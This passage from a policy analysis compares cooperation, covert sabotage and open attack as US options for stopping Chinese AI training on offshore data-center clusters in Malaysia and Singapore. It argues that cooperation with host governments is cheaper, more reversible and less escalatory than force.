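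Much of the property at risk is American. Bain Capital owns Bridge Data Centres, which owns one of the three main Johor sites. Amir describes Malaysia's largest data center users as "generally western-dominated". In Singapore, an American and a local company can share a building, as an economist pointed out in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, so an attack on a Chinese tenant's servers might also disable an American company's servers on the next floor. Recovery can be slow, as Amazon found after the Iranian strikes.

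Losing host governments' cooperation would probably do more lasting harm to American policy than the damage to property. The United States now depends on these governments and on data center operators to find smuggled chips and identify Chinese customers. Malaysia has offered to tell American officials which facilities hold particular chips, Singapore lets them inspect companies, and Indonesia apparently sent its police to search an office on their behalf. These governments would have little reason to continue if they thought the United States might use the information to select targets. Even countries that had never been attacked might refuse to admit American inspectors. A serious public threat of force could have some of the same effect even before an attack.

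A strike would also damage American alliances. Singapore could restrict the use of its bases when American forces most needed them. Japan, South Korea and the Philippines would see that hosting a Chinese company's servers could expose a friendly country to American attack. They might still stay close to Washington because they fear China, but their governments would find it harder to defend the alliance at home.

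An American strike would set a precedent that is especially dangerous for the United States, because its companies run so many data centers abroad, including in Southeast Asia. If Washington claimed the right to destroy a foreign cluster because of the model a tenant was training there, China could make the same claim about an American cluster. Iran has already struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf, and an American strike in Malaysia would make it harder for Washington to persuade other governments to treat such attacks as unacceptable.

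### Cooperation, sabotage and open attack

The ratings below are judgments about the offshore clusters only. Covert sabotage means secretly interfering with the computers, or the training work on them, without the host's consent.

| | Cooperation with the host or operator | Covert sabotage | Open attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days for a few named tenants; weeks or months for a general cut-off | Probably months to prepare; the effect could be quick | Fast once ordered |
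| Reliability | High with a willing host and an honest operator; low if either resists | Low to medium | High for destroying chips; medium for stopping the Chinese developer |
| Reversibility | High | Medium, depending on the damage | Very low |
| Risk of escalation | Low in peacetime; medium alongside a strike on China | Medium while it stays secret; high if the host finds out | Very high |

Cooperation is much easier to reverse than a strike. If officials are wrong about a tenant, the operator can restore its access the next day and someone can pay for the lost time. That compensation would be affordable. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, suspending all 1.2 million offshore H100-equivalents for 30 days would cost operators about $1.7 billion in income, less than the $2.5 billion that ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster was expected to cost. Penalties for broken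 contracts would add to that.

Sabotage has three drawbacks, even though it seems to avoid both a long negotiation and an open war. A tenant can restore its work from a saved copy. An attacker that misidentified the tenant might damage a hospital's records or an American company's model. Any attacker would also be acting against a host government that was probably willing to help.

Sabotage in a friendly country can go badly, as it did for France in 1985, when its agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland and killed a photographer. New Zealand police arrested two of the agents within days. France first denied involvement, but its defense minister later resigned over the affair, and France apologized and paid New Zealand $7 million. A cyber operation might leave no agents to arrest, but investigators could still trace it, and the host would have the damaged machines as evidence.

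An open attack would be the surest way to destroy a particular building, but it might not stop the developer, which could already have copied its model to China or moved to another site. The attacker would also have started a second conflict, with the host country, while fighting China.

The best argument for force is therefore speed, and it applies only if the host refuses or stalls while a training run that the attacker considers intolerable is days from completion. The attacker would also need good evidence about which cluster was involved. Leaders in that position might decide that the consequences of a strike were acceptable, but such evidence usually comes from the host or the operator.

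The United States could make that case less likely by preparing for cooperation in peacetime. It could ask hosts to give themselves the power to suspend a named tenant within 24 hours, grant chip licenses only if leases include a clause allowing this, and agree in advance on who would compensate the operator. Chinese customers would notice the clause and might keep their most important work in China. Host governments would also want a guarantee that Washington would not use the power just to help American companies win business.
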